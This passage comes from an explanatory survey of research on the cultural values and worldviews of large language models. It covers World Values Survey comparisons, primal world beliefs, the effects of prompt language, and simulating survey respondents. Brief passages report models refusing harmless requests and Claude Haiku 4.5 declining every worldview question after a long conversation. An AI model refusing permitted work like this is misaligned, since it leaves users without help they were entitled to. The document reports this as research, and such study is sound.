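Here $z_i$ is how far the answer to question $i$ lies from the international average, in standard deviations, and $w_i$ is that question's weight on the axis. Protestant Europe lies on the self-expression side, Catholic countries such as Italy lie near the middle, and most Muslim countries lie towards the corner of traditional and survival values.

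### Early results

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and others compared LLMs' answers to opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. The base models answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Durmus and others then included other countries and found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

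In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and others at Harvard gave GPT models the World Values Survey and found that their answers were closest to those of people in Western societies (reported in MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). The more a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the more the models' answers resembled those of its people. In 2024, Yan Tao and others placed five OpenAI models on a map of cultural values and found them nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

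Almost all of this evidence came from American models, most of which are now obsolete.

### Beyond Sweden

In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models, including some from China and from the French company Mistral. All fell in the self-expression half of the survey's cultural map, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). Many gave answers that were more secular, and showed more concern for the environment and civil rights, than those of the average respondent in any country. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash landed further along the self-expression axis than Sweden, the country at its far end.

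This sounds more extreme than it is, because a country's position averages over people who disagree. Suppose that 70% of Swedes give the tolerant answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions, so Sweden scores 0.7. A model that always gave the most common Swedish answer would score 1.0, well beyond Sweden. The map therefore shows which direction models lean more reliably than it shows how far.

The models also disagreed with one another, as the extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) show. When *The Economist* asked them whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek flatly disagreed. On questions from a regular poll of American voters, though, nearly all the models leaned left. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. Grok models were more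 centrist on economics but as socially liberal as the rest.

### Chinese models with American answers

The Chinese government requires LLMs made in China to embed socialist values. Haslett and colleagues tested whether this makes them answer like Chinese people. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people had answered. They also used a questionnaire of 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, which about 500 people from each country answered.

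Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each respondent's ratings to average zero. They then compared a model's ratings $m$ with a person's ratings $h$ using the cosine:

$$\cos(m,h)=\frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

After the rescaling, this is the correlation between the two sets of answers. A model and a person score 1 if they rank and space the items the same way, even if one is stricter about everything.

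All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. A few questions accounted for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, which the models and the Americans rated above every other concern and the Chinese participants rated about average. Telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the skew toward American answers only slightly.

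The main World Values Survey comparison leaves out five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they refused to answer some questions (such as whether abortion is justifiable) in all 20 runs. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so part of the models' apparent Americanness could come from the measure. The measure can't explain all of it, because each of the 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the average Chinese answers did.

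### Is the world good, safe, enticing and alive?

The World Values Survey mostly covers what people approve of. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, instead gave eight models an 18-item inventory of primal world beliefs, which are beliefs about what the world is like. One item is "Most things in life are kind of boring." Each model saw one item at a time, with no memory of its earlier answers, and replied with one of six phrases, scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Some items are worded in reverse, so the researchers flipped those scores before averaging. They ran the inventory ten times per model and compared the results with those of 5,171 people.

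| Scale | A high score means that the world is | Human mean | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good overall | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 |
| Safe | safe and cooperative, not dangerous and cut-throat | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 |
| Enticing | abundant and fascinating, not dull | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 |
| Alive | full of purpose, not mechanical and indifferent | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 |

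As a group, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing, and the models differed from one another less than people do. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores for Good and Safe. Claude Opus 5, one of the two newest models in the study, was close to the human mean on every scale except Alive.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues call this a darker worldview, but that is only partly right. The four results are not independent, since Good is an average of all the Safe and Enticing items and two of the Alive items. Alive, where the gap is largest, measures whether respondents believe that "What happens in the world is meant to happen" and that events seem to happen in order to help them. An atheist who loves life could score low on it, and so could any assistant that has learned to deny having a life that events could help with. The low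 Alive scores may be another sign of the secular outlook that *The Economist* found, and the low Safe scores are better evidence of a darker worldview.

The researchers also gave the models a second survey of 42 questions, with 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and the purpose of life, and some of the answers were more cheerful. On 53 of the positions, all the models gave the same answer in every run. They all described political and social arrangements as unjust, but they also favoured cooperation and harmony with nature and were optimistic about whether life is worth living. They split over whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. This survey has no human results for comparison. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of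 AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and similar models are also much more optimistic than people about human-level AI.

### How easily the answers move

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then assigned the models roles before asking the questions. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher had no effect on its primal beliefs. Telling it that it was a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, had small effects. The same roles changed many more answers on the survey of 119 positions. For instance, both tax accountant roles made models more inclined to put people at the centre of nature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

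A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and "boundless care" raised the scores for Safe and Alive. In another test, two copies of a model talked about anything they liked for 60 messages, and then one of them took the inventory. Scores rose on all four scales and moved closer to the human range. Many of these conversations drifted into expressions of gratitude and meditative half-sentences, a pattern that Anthropic had earlier named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek fell into this pattern, but Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

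A model will naturally describe a kinder world after writing a long text in which it thanks itself. So the low scores measure how an assistant answers when nothing precedes the question, and may not hold in the middle of a long conversation.

The study also used 300 harmful requests to test whether worldview is connected to behaviour. After the free conversations, every model with room to improve gave safe responses more often. A change in beliefs may not be the reason, because conversations about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. Across the different prompts, the change in worldview that correlated most strongly with the change in safety was a shift towards saying that moral standards are relative (0.66). The researchers picked this dimension out of 39 after seeing the results. It also correlated with refusals of harmless requests (0.53), so it may only reflect a general readiness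 to refuse.

### One base model and its descendant

To find out where the low scores come from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the inventory to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive and just below it on Enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive. This put it below the human range on all three, close to the eight other models. The two versions did not differ on Enticing.

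The simplest interpretation is that the base model expresses the outlook of the people who wrote its training text and that post-training makes that outlook more negative. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to expect harm in many kinds of requests may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. They acknowledge that one pair of models can't settle this.

One pair can show that something in Meta's post-training changed these answers. The statistical test rules out luck in the repeated runs, but it doesn't show which part of the post-training caused the change or whether another company's would have the same effect. Meta trained the model on example answers, on those of its own answers that a program predicting human ratings scored highest, and on pairs of better and worse replies. Any of these could be responsible, and safety was only one of the aims.

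The base model's human-like scores may also come from near-random answers. A program that picked one of the six phrases at random would average 2.5 on every scale. That is inside the human range for Safe and Alive, just below it for Good (by 0.12) and further below it for Enticing. The base model's results follow nearly the same pattern, and its answers varied so much that the researchers ran it 20 times instead of ten. In the cognitive bias tests discussed earlier, base models scored near zero because they weren't really responding to the question. If the same happened here, post-training did more to create a definite outlook than to darken an existing one. Researchers could check this by testing whether the base model answers "the world is a dangerous place" and "I tend to see the world as pretty safe" in opposite ways, as someone with an opinion would.

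The results for the eight models also fit poorly with the suggestion that learning to refuse harmful requests makes models more negative about the world. Claude Opus 5 almost never complied with the harmful requests, yet it expressed one of the most positive outlooks. GPT-4.1 nano complied far more often and expressed the most negative view of how good and safe the world is. If the suggestion were right, we would expect the opposite pattern, though eight models are too few to rule it out.

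### Removing refusals and adding consciousness

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied the question by altering models' internal activations. In many post-trained models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. The researchers removed this direction from three small Llama and Gemma models to simulate the absence of safety training. In a separate experiment, they added a "consciousness vector", a direction that makes a model more likely to agree that it is conscious.

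Removing the refusal direction and adding the consciousness vector both brought the models' answers closer to those of Americans on 95 questions from the General Social Survey about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. When asked whether there is life after death, people averaged 0.61 on a scale from −1 (a firm no) to +1 (a firm yes), while the unmodified models averaged −0.73. Removing the refusal direction raised the models' average to −0.07, and adding the consciousness vector raised it to 0.53.

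Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model not to claim consciousness also suppresses harmless human beliefs, such as belief in God or in the minds of animals. But their interventions don't make models more human-like across the board. They also asked the models and 500 people how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10:

| | Unmodified models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
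|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The unmodified models already matched people on everything except animals. With the consciousness vector, they attributed nearly as much of a mind to machines as to animals, and about as much as to human beings (7.11), whereas people distinguish sharply between animals and machines. The vector may work partly by making a model more likely to attribute a mind to anything, or simply to agree, which would also bring its answers about God closer to those of a fairly religious population.

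Comparing Llama-3-8B before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. The angle between the direction for safe replies and the direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°, so the two became somewhat more opposed. The direction for working out what other people believe did not change. Post-training therefore seems to alter beliefs that nobody set out to change, at least in this small model.

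### The text, the choice of text or post-training?

The training text clearly matters. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and showed stronger support for law and order than those of any of the 25 leading models. It was the only model outside the self-expression half of the map, though it was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Talkie differs from the other models in more than the age of its text, but the text very probably contributes to its patriotic answers.

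Models also train on only a selection of what people have written, because developers choose the text and can only choose from what exists. About half the text on the web is in English. English made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, with 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones. A model trained on this mixture learns mostly from English speakers. The language of the question can matter too. Han and Liu found that models' answers to 260 World Values Survey items clustered more by language than by model.

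GPT-3 gives a rare view of a large model's values before much post-training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which the base model summarised texts whose values differ from mainstream American ones. One text set out the principles behind Australia's gun laws, under which owning a firearm is a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary warned that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns, leaving people with no right to defend themselves, and urged Australians to contact their representatives. GPT-3 also turned a feminist passage by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice about how men and women naturally differ, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better, perhaps because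 their drafters had written them to suit many cultures.

Johnson and colleagues ran each English text only six times and chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't estimate from their study how often GPT-3 did this. GPT-3 sounded American, and in the gun example it sounded like an American conservative. Today's assistants sound like American liberals. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar change between base models and models trained on human feedback. The training text may therefore explain why models sound American, while post-training may have more influence on which Americans they sound like. This would fit the idea that post-training selects a character from the many that a base model can imitate.

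Haslett and colleagues suggest that post-training selects this character as a side effect of making models harmless. Developers on both sides of the Pacific train for harmlessness, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, the concern that Americans rate highest. This explanation works less well for the World Values Survey questions, because people who think corporal punishment does children good won't agree that opposing it is simply a way to avoid harm. The blogger at Why Evolution Is True concludes instead that the models are progressive because progressive academics make them, but developers' politics wouldn't easily explain why Musk's models are as socially liberal as the others, or why Chinese companies' models rate homosexuality as more justifiable than Chinese people do.

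Chinese developers may also have trained on text generated by American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. If so, the effects of the choice of text and of post-training are hard to separate, because one company's post-training affects the text that another company trains on.

The evidence is weakest for primal beliefs, where almost all of it comes from Llama 3.1. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose giving the inventory to a model whose developers publish a copy after every stage of training, and training separate versions on ratings for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For the cultural map, it would be useful to post-train one base model twice on the same prompts, once with ratings from Swedes and once from Nigerians. If the two versions landed far apart on the map, the raters would matter more than the text.

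### Are the answers worth anything?

All these results depend on the assumption that a model's reply to a survey item reflects something stable. Paul Röttger and others (2024) challenged this with the Political Compass, a popular online test of political views. Researchers usually force the model to pick one of the options, but Röttger's team found that models gave different answers when they could reply in their own words. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and on small changes in wording. Khan and others (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing how a survey presents its questions could alter which cultures a model seemed to resemble. They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some subjects didn't predict its agreement on others.

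Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested part of this objection. They reworded all 18 items of the inventory and gave the new versions to the eight models ten times each. Average scores moved by only 0.15 points on the six-point scale, which also makes it unlikely that the models were repeating published answers to familiar items. Scores varied less between runs of the same model than between different models. On the survey of 119 positions, the researchers shuffled the options every time. Two runs of the same model differed on an average of 13% of the questions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least consistent, with its runs differing on 21%.

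The inventory therefore measures something repeatable. But many of the rewritten items are very close to the originals ("events are happening" becomes "events happen"). All of them also keep the six fixed replies, so the test doesn't address the complaint about forced choice. Answers can also be consistent because they are stock replies, as when a person always says "fine, thanks". Some models also decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 worldview questions when they were asked on their own, but declined every one after a long conversation with a copy of itself, saying that answering would make it sound more certain than it was.

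### Values in real conversations

Another approach is to study a model's replies to its users instead of its survey answers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. It kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies called for judgement and not just facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and listed the values each reply showed. For example, if a user complains that her job doesn't suit her and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the reply shows the value "personal agency".

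The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are the values of a good employee, and they don't show whether Claude's worldview is closer to that of people in Sweden or in Nigeria.

Many other values depended on the subject. Claude stressed "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. It also adapted to its users, supporting the values they expressed in about 43% of the conversations and resisting them in about 5%, mostly when someone wanted harmful or explicit material. When a user expressed a value, Claude repeated it in 20% of the cases where it was being supportive, but in only 1% of those where it strongly resisted.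 Surveys don't measure this adaptation, because their questions don't come from a user whose values the model could agree with.

The method has its own weaknesses. Claude judged Claude's replies, and a model trained to be helpful may be quick to see helpfulness. People who checked a sample agreed with its labels 98.8% of the time, but agreeing that a label fits is easier than noticing a missing one. The study covers only one company's models, which have since been superseded. Users' requests also shaped all the results. For example, when someone asks for a clear cover letter, Claude will express clarity as a value in its reply.

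Surveys and conversations also measure different things. Claude could value thoroughness whether it thought the world was safe or dangerous. But a model's worldview should affect the advice it gives in conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated her unfairly. A model that thinks people are basically good might encourage her to forgive, while one that thinks they are selfish might tell her to be careful. They offer this only as an illustration, but it would make a good experiment. Researchers could collect many such requests, have people rate how trusting each model's advice is, and check whether the ratings correlate with the models' survey scores. If they didn't, we would learn little from the surveys beyond how models answer them.

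## Does a model's worldview change with the language it is asked in?

If a language carries its own view of the world, the same model should answer the same question differently in English and in Chinese. Survey researchers know that the language of an interview can affect people's answers, and *Implicit bias in digital health* compares this effect with prompting a model in different languages. Models are in one way better subjects than bilingual people, because researchers can reset them between questions and change little besides the language.

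### Overlapping circles and healthy cigarettes

Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang ran the best-known test, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*. They measured social orientation and cognitive style, which psychologists use to compare cultures. Social orientation is how far someone puts personal goals ahead of the group's. Cognitive style is how someone habitually thinks. Analytic thinkers concentrate on the object and on formal logic, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to context. Earlier research, summarized in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), had found Americans to be more independent and analytic, and Chinese people more interdependent and holistic.

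Lu and colleagues gave each task to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the main tasks:

| Task | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Pick two circles that show how close a person is to family or colleagues | The circles overlapped more |
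| Rate whether someone's behaviour comes from personality or circumstances | Circumstances mattered more |
| Judge a valid argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants | The models rejected the logic more often |
| Estimate the chance that two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | The chance was higher |

The language also affected advice. When the prompt was in Chinese, the models were more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" than one about "your peace of mind".

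Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. A common measure of size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}} - \bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a study of people, $s$ measures how much individuals differ. In repeated runs of one model, it measures only how much that model varies, which may be far less, so a small change in the model's answers can produce a large $d$. For example, if a model averages 5.2 in Chinese and 5.0 in English on a seven-point scale, and $s$ is 0.25 across its runs, $d$ is 0.8. The same difference in a group of people with an $s$ of 1 gives a $d$ of 0.2.

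### A replication that found almost nothing

The study used only two models, both now old, and between 4 and 12 items per task. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to repeat its results with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four main tasks, because Lu and colleagues hadn't released their own items.

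In one task, the models rated from 0 to 1 how likely a situation was to improve. Their ratings differed by 0.005 on average between the two languages, while a reminder that people grow and change raised the ratings by 0.165. Qwen's ratings of the causes of behaviour were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, and ERNIE's were 0.18 points lower. The language had no effect on judgements of logical arguments. In the circles task, only ERNIE behaved as it had in the original study.

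Sun and Wang conclude that the original results were artefacts of particular models and tasks. But their own prompts may have hidden part of the effect:

- Their instructions tell the models not to assume unstated details such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating when a scenario says too little.
- Their description of the task on the causes of behaviour says that models had to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes answers in English resemble those in Chinese.
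- Lu and colleagues had asked models to rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". Sun and Wang replaced these with questions about whether conflicts and other situations would improve, which have little to do with loyalty to a group.

The effect disappears with some changes of prompt and model. Whether newer models would still show it with the original materials is unknown.

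### Different answers, but rarely local ones

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. Native speakers corrected the translations. Some prompts changed only the language and asked how a human would answer. Others asked in English how, for example, a Turkish person would answer. A third group combined the two, such as by asking in Turkish how a Turkish person would answer.

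Changing the language changed the models' answers about as much as asking for a national perspective did, but it hardly brought them closer to those of people who speak that language. The table shows how well the models' scores correlated with people's scores across countries, averaged over the ten models. The four dimensions come from a survey designed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

| Dimension | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
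|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

On the survey's other two dimensions, the correlations for language alone were −0.04 and 0.19. A model asked to answer as a Turkish person therefore does better in English than in Turkish on these four dimensions. It may be relying partly on stereotypes, as when Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, began with "Comrade". The individual correlations are imprecise because there are so few countries.

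Neither method removed the models' lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The gap between the models and people is widest on the questions about which countries disagree most. The study measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. When people rated how justifiable homosexuality is, this figure was 0.59. For the models, it was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when they answered in English as people of different nationalities.

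Haslett and colleagues found a similarly weak effect. Their models leaned towards American answers even though the researchers compared the Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, using the participants' own language made the models' answers more similar to theirs by only 0.04 across all the prompts, and so did giving the model their nationality. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), researchers asked models to simulate Chinese public opinion. Prompts in Chinese helped most models on questions about capitalism but didn't consistently help on other subjects.

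Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, seem to disagree, since they found that answers cluster by language more than by model. They asked four American and Chinese models each question 300 times per language and compared the full distributions of answers, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

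The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Chinese, the divergence is about 0.07. For most questions it was close to zero, but for a minority the language mattered much more. So language can make more difference to the answers than the choice of model does, even though it doesn't change most answers much. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results are compatible with the other studies.

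### Grammar, neighbours or a guess about the user?

At least three things could make a model answer differently in Chinese.

1. **The vocabulary and grammar themselves.** English speakers have to say "I need help", while Chinese speakers can simply say "need help". *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) connects this with a less individual idea of the self. This is the explanation closest to Whorf.
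2. **The community that wrote the texts.** Chinese text mostly comes from people who live in Chinese-speaking societies, and a model that predicts it well will pick up what those people tend to say.
3. **A guess about the user.** A question in Chinese probably comes from a Chinese speaker, and the model may adapt its answer to what such a person would expect.

The second and third overlap, because a model can only adapt to Chinese speakers if it has learned something about them. But the explanations predict different results when researchers vary one thing at a time:

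| Comparison | Vocabulary and grammar | Community's texts | Guess about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, but training texts from different communities | Same answers | Different answers | Same answers, if the prompt says who is asking |
| One language and model, but users from different countries | Same answers | Same answers | Different answers |
| Two languages, but the prompt describes the same user | Different answers | Different answers | Same answers |

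Talkie is the best example of the first comparison. Its pre-1931 training text probably contributes to its traditional and patriotic answers. English grammar has changed little since 1931, so grammar can't explain why Talkie differs from today's assistants. This is evidence that a model's worldview comes more from the community that wrote its training text than from the language itself.

A language used in several countries offers another test. MIT Sloan points out that people in Singapore and Malaysia widely use English, although most English training text comes from more individualistic countries. Researchers could train one model on English text from Singapore and another on English text from the United States, then compare their answers. Han and Liu made a rougher comparison of this kind with one language in two scripts, using the survey's simplified Chinese version from mainland China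 and its traditional Chinese version from Taiwan. The models' answers were nearly the same in both. This is only weak evidence that grammar shapes the answers, because the mainland version leaves out some sensitive questions, where we would most expect the two communities to differ. The models may also have learned to treat the two scripts as one language.

Han and Liu describe a 2025 study which found that models memorise Chinese state propaganda from their training data, and that this makes their answers more favourable to the government, particularly when the prompt is in Chinese. Chinese grammar doesn't favour any government, so this is clearer evidence that the effect comes from the texts a language community writes.

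This explanation could still be right even though Chinese prompts don't bring models' answers close to those of Chinese survey respondents. The people who write most of the text in a language aren't a representative sample of its speakers, and post-training may also push models towards the same answers in every language.

### Telling a model who is involved

One way to test the third explanation is to give models a cultural cue in English. When Lu and colleagues told the models, in English, "You are an average person born and living in China", the models' answers shifted towards those they gave in Chinese. A model can therefore produce the pattern without any Chinese words in the prompt, though Chinese prompts may work differently.

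A study of mental health, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, varied the two separately. ChatGPT-4o rated how depressed someone was from a description:

| What changed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Message in English | 68.2 |
| Message in Chinese | 66.7 |
| Description of Chinese speakers living in China | 68.6 |
| Description of English speakers living in the United States | 66.3 |

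Writing the message in Chinese lowered ChatGPT's depression rating, while describing the person as Chinese raised it. These differences are small, but they are hard to explain if the language affected the rating only by making ChatGPT treat the person as Chinese. ChatGPT was also more likely to recommend a therapist when the message was in English (81 compared with 72), and the description of the people had no significant effect on this.

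Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found a similar mismatch in newer models. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. The models answered in 12 languages other than English, and the researchers translated those answers. The models also answered in English as a "native speaker" of each language. One user complained that her boyfriend always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to." When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, but when it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

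Overall, the models used more words about friendship and support in the native-speaker role, but gave advice that was less concrete and less considerate of the other person's feelings. They also favoured confrontation more often in this role when they had to choose a course of action. Translating the answers could account for part of the difference in style, but could not account for the difference in chosen actions. Translating the questions could have affected both.

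These roles aren't an ideal test of the third explanation, because they specify who is answering, while the explanation is about who is asking. A better prompt would keep the question in English and have the user mention that she is Korean and lives in Seoul. If the model's advice then matched its advice in Korean, its guess about the user would probably be enough to explain the Korean advice.

Translation also complicates the first explanation. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but not in Chinese. But the Chinese phrase emphasises being considerate, so the models were answering a slightly different question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found similar problems in official survey translations. Where the English asks about "having casual sex", the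 Arabic asks about sex outside marriage. A model that answers these two questions differently may have the same values in both languages.

### One set of concepts for many languages

Knowing whether a model has separate concepts for each language would help us choose between these explanations. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT and ERNIE process Chinese prompts "directly in Chinese". They may not translate the prompt as a separate step, but we can't infer from this which representations they use internally.

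In 2021 Nora Kassner and two colleagues found that multilingual BERT, a small early model from Google, stored facts about people and places in a way that depended on language. It tended to answer with information from the culture associated with the question's language.

Later work found more sharing between languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and three colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English text. They applied the network's final step to the activations in its middle layers, to see which word the network would produce if it stopped there. When the right answer was a Chinese word, its English equivalent was often more probable in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that are closer to English than to other languages,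 rather than translating everything into English.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while other features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model produced a word meaning "small" instead of one meaning "large" in each language. This is causal evidence that the model uses part of the same computation across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features across languages than a smaller model did.

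This makes a strong Whorfian reading of models unlikely, at least for simple concepts. If Chinese and English prompts activate the same representation of smallness, the language of the prompt doesn't give the model a separate way of thinking about size. Shared representations would also help explain why so many survey answers barely change. But an idea such as duty to one's parents may lack the close equivalents that "small" has in most languages. Even if the concepts are the same, the model could link them differently in each language, or adjust its answer to who is probably asking.

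Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would ask a model in Chinese to rate how justifiable divorce is, then change only the features that track the language, so that the model answers in English. If the model still gave its Chinese rating, the rating must have come from something it had already worked out from the question. If it gave its usual English rating instead, the language features themselves would affect the opinion.

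Language could still shape a model's worldview through the training data. If the shared concepts formed mainly from English text, they may carry the associations of English speakers into every other language. The main training language would then matter more than the language of the question, and a user who switched to Chinese would get much the same outlook.

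## Where do models differ from people, and can they still predict them?

Whether a model behaves as people do is a separate question from whether it can predict what they will do. An LLM could predict people's mistakes without making them, as a chess teacher can with the traps beginners fall into. For example, it might put the chance that the graceful stranger is a dancer at 17% and also predict that most people would put it much higher. There is a hint of this in the survey results, where models matched the differences between countries better when researchers asked in English how, say, a Turkish person would answer than when they simply asked in Turkish.

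The two questions matter to different users. Some pollsters and market researchers want to replace participants with simulated ones, a practice called silicon sampling. For this, the simulated group has to resemble a real one. A charity choosing between two appeals only needs the model to predict which will work better.

### The same average, a different crowd

Suppose ten people each receive $10 and can share it with a stranger. Five give nothing and five give $6, so the average gift is $3. Suppose a model, asked the same question ten times, gives $3 each time. The averages match, but no person gave $3. Based on the model's answers, we would predict that nobody gives at least $5, when half of the people did.

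Researchers often try to restore the variety by giving each run a persona, such as a 60-year-old Republican from Ohio. This recovers only part of it. The variance of people's answers $Y$ splits into differences between groups $G$ and differences within them:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y\mid G]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid G)\big]$$

A model can predict individuals well and still understate how much people's answers vary. Suppose half the population lives in cities and rates a policy 6 out of 10 on average, the other half lives in the country and rates it 4 on average, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. The total variance is 1 (between groups) + 4 (within groups) = 5. A model that gives every persona its group's average has a variance of only 1. But as measured by squared error, that average is the best guess for each person if we know only where that person lives.

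Early studies found this lack of variety. Peter Park and two co-authors tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 and couldn't analyse six of them, because the model gave almost the same answer in every run. In 2024 James Bisbee and others had ChatGPT rate social and political groups while playing Americans with particular characteristics. The averages were close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied less. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a society of LLMs is also more uniform than a human one, and more inclined to cooperate.

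### Asking for 19 shekels

A simple game shows how far apart the two distributions can be. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

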